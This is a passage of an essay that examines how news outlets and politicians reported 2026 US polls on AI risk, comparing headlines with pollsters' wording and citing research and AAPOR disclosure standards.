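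Politicians have used polls on AI in a similar way. Senator Bernie Sanders wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* on 2 April 2026 that AI was a threat to jobs, equality, connection, democracy "and maybe the human race", and that Congress had to act. The passage that Currier (2026) reposted on an ethics blog cites three figures from Quinnipiac's March poll, published three days earlier: 55% thought AI would do more harm than good, 70% thought it would lead to fewer jobs, and only 5% thought the people and organisations leading AI development represented them. Quinnipiac had asked about harm in people's day-to-day lives. Sanders left out that phrase, but the change is slight because his previous sentence was about AI's effect on Americans' lives. More notably, he used figures about work, daily life and who leads AI development to support an argument that extended to a threat to the human race.

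Common Dreams, a progressive news site, put Politico's 63% in a headline whose second half is about "corruption" in the industry. The line beneath it quotes another senator, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who wanted to "pump the brakes until we have rules in place", with mandatory safeguards and a testing regime. Someone who reads only the top of the page could easily conclude that 63% of Americans agreed with Van Hollen, but 48% backed a pause in the same poll.

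International Business Times said President Trump had repeatedly tried to present opposition to AI and data centres as partisan, and countered that CNN's polling had found these were not partisan issues. That is true of regulation, where majorities of Democrats (85%), independents (67%) and Republicans (63%) told CNN the federal government hadn't done enough. CNN linked this result to calls for rules from both Sanders and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. But 김 reports that negative views of the pace of AI and of data-centre construction were more than 20 points more common among Democrats than among Republicans. A gap that large is partisan by ordinary standards, even if both parties lean the same way.

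People on any side of the argument can usually find a figure that suits them. Three polls in September 2026 asked Americans to weigh safety against leadership in AI:

| Poll | For safety | For the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 81% | 14% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 73% | 23% |
| Politico/Public First | 43% | 37% |

Politico's question seems to have stated the tradeoff. Sputnik reports that 43% found it acceptable for the United States to fall behind other countries in AI if that was necessary to make systems safer, while 37% would accept the risks for the sake of American leadership. A campaigner for regulation would naturally cite the first row and an AI company the last, and both would be quoting accurately. The last row got far less attention than the same poll's finding about the destruction of humanity.

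### In defence of the headlines

Reuters' eight-word headline conveyed the gist of Ipsos's 19-word statement, as well as who held the opinion and how many of them there were. Headlines have to be short, so no editor could have also fitted in the uncontrollable effects, the two degrees of agreement and the undecided.

Length doesn't explain the missing "could", however. "AI could threaten humanity's future, 61% of Americans say" is one word longer.

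The article under the headline is a better defence of Reuters. Its first sentence restored "could", and it included the 22% who disagreed and the 17% who weren't sure, along with the sample size, dates and credibility interval. Reuters also reported that crime and the economy ranked higher, a useful warning against reading the 61% as evidence that AI was a political priority, even if the figures it used weren't really comparable. The Hill kept most of these details. Business Insider dropped the undecided, the sample size and the dates, and kept only the observation that nearly three times as many people agreed as disagreed.

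Headlines can also misrepresent a poll without exaggerating the public's alarm. The Argument's headline said that voters "think AI could end humanity and don't care." "Could" was too weak, because those voters had told the magazine that extinction was *likely*, as Jain reports, and "don't care" overstated their indifference. CBS News ran a fairer headline in the same month that Futurism described the country as terrified. "Americans want to slow development but not stop it" gives the main result and its limit in nine words.

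Still, a good article may not undo a bad headline. In *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (2014), Ullrich Ecker and colleagues found that misleading headlines affected what readers remembered and concluded, even though the articles contained the accurate information. Those headlines misled mainly by emphasising a secondary point, so dropping a "could" might have a smaller effect.

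### What research and professional standards add

Studies of election polls suggest that outlets prefer results that seem newsworthy. In *Transforming Stability into Change* (2020), Erik Gahner Larsen and Zoltán Fazekas traced how more than four thousand news articles covered all the political polls in Denmark over several years. Opinion was mostly stable, but the coverage was largely about change, because outlets made stories out of small, statistically insignificant shifts. Polls about AI and humanity seldom have earlier results to compare with, so reporters can't pick out changes in the same way, but they can pick the most dramatic question in a long survey. Reuters and Futurism both picked the one about humanity's future.

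Exaggeration in the news sometimes begins with the press release. A 2014 study in the medical journal *BMJ* by Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases from British universities with the health news that followed. When a release exaggerated its advice to readers, 58% of the news stories did so too, compared with 17% when the release was accurate. The AI polls fit this pattern poorly. Ipsos's release strengthened one verb, but Reuters' opening sentence went back to "could", and Quinnipiac's release was more careful than the newspaper's rewrite of it. In both cases the larger changes came after the pollster's release.

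The American Association for Public Opinion Research, the main professional body for pollsters in the United States, has a code of ethics that lists what its members must disclose when they publish results. The list includes:

- who paid for the research and who conducted it
- the exact wording of the questions and answer options
- the population, how the pollster found the sample, and its size
- the method and dates of interviewing
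- how the pollster weighted the data, and how precise the results are

Under the code, members should also try, where practicable, to correct others' distortions of their findings. But the code applies to pollsters, not to the newspapers that report on them, and no pollster could follow up on every rewrite of a widely reported figure.

The four outlets that reported the 61% could have included most of the items on that list in a line or two, and three of them gave the sample size and dates. None printed Ipsos's statement, which would have helped readers more than any other item because nearly every change in the first table is a change of wording. A reader who had the original sentence could have spotted such a change without knowing anything about samples or margins of error.
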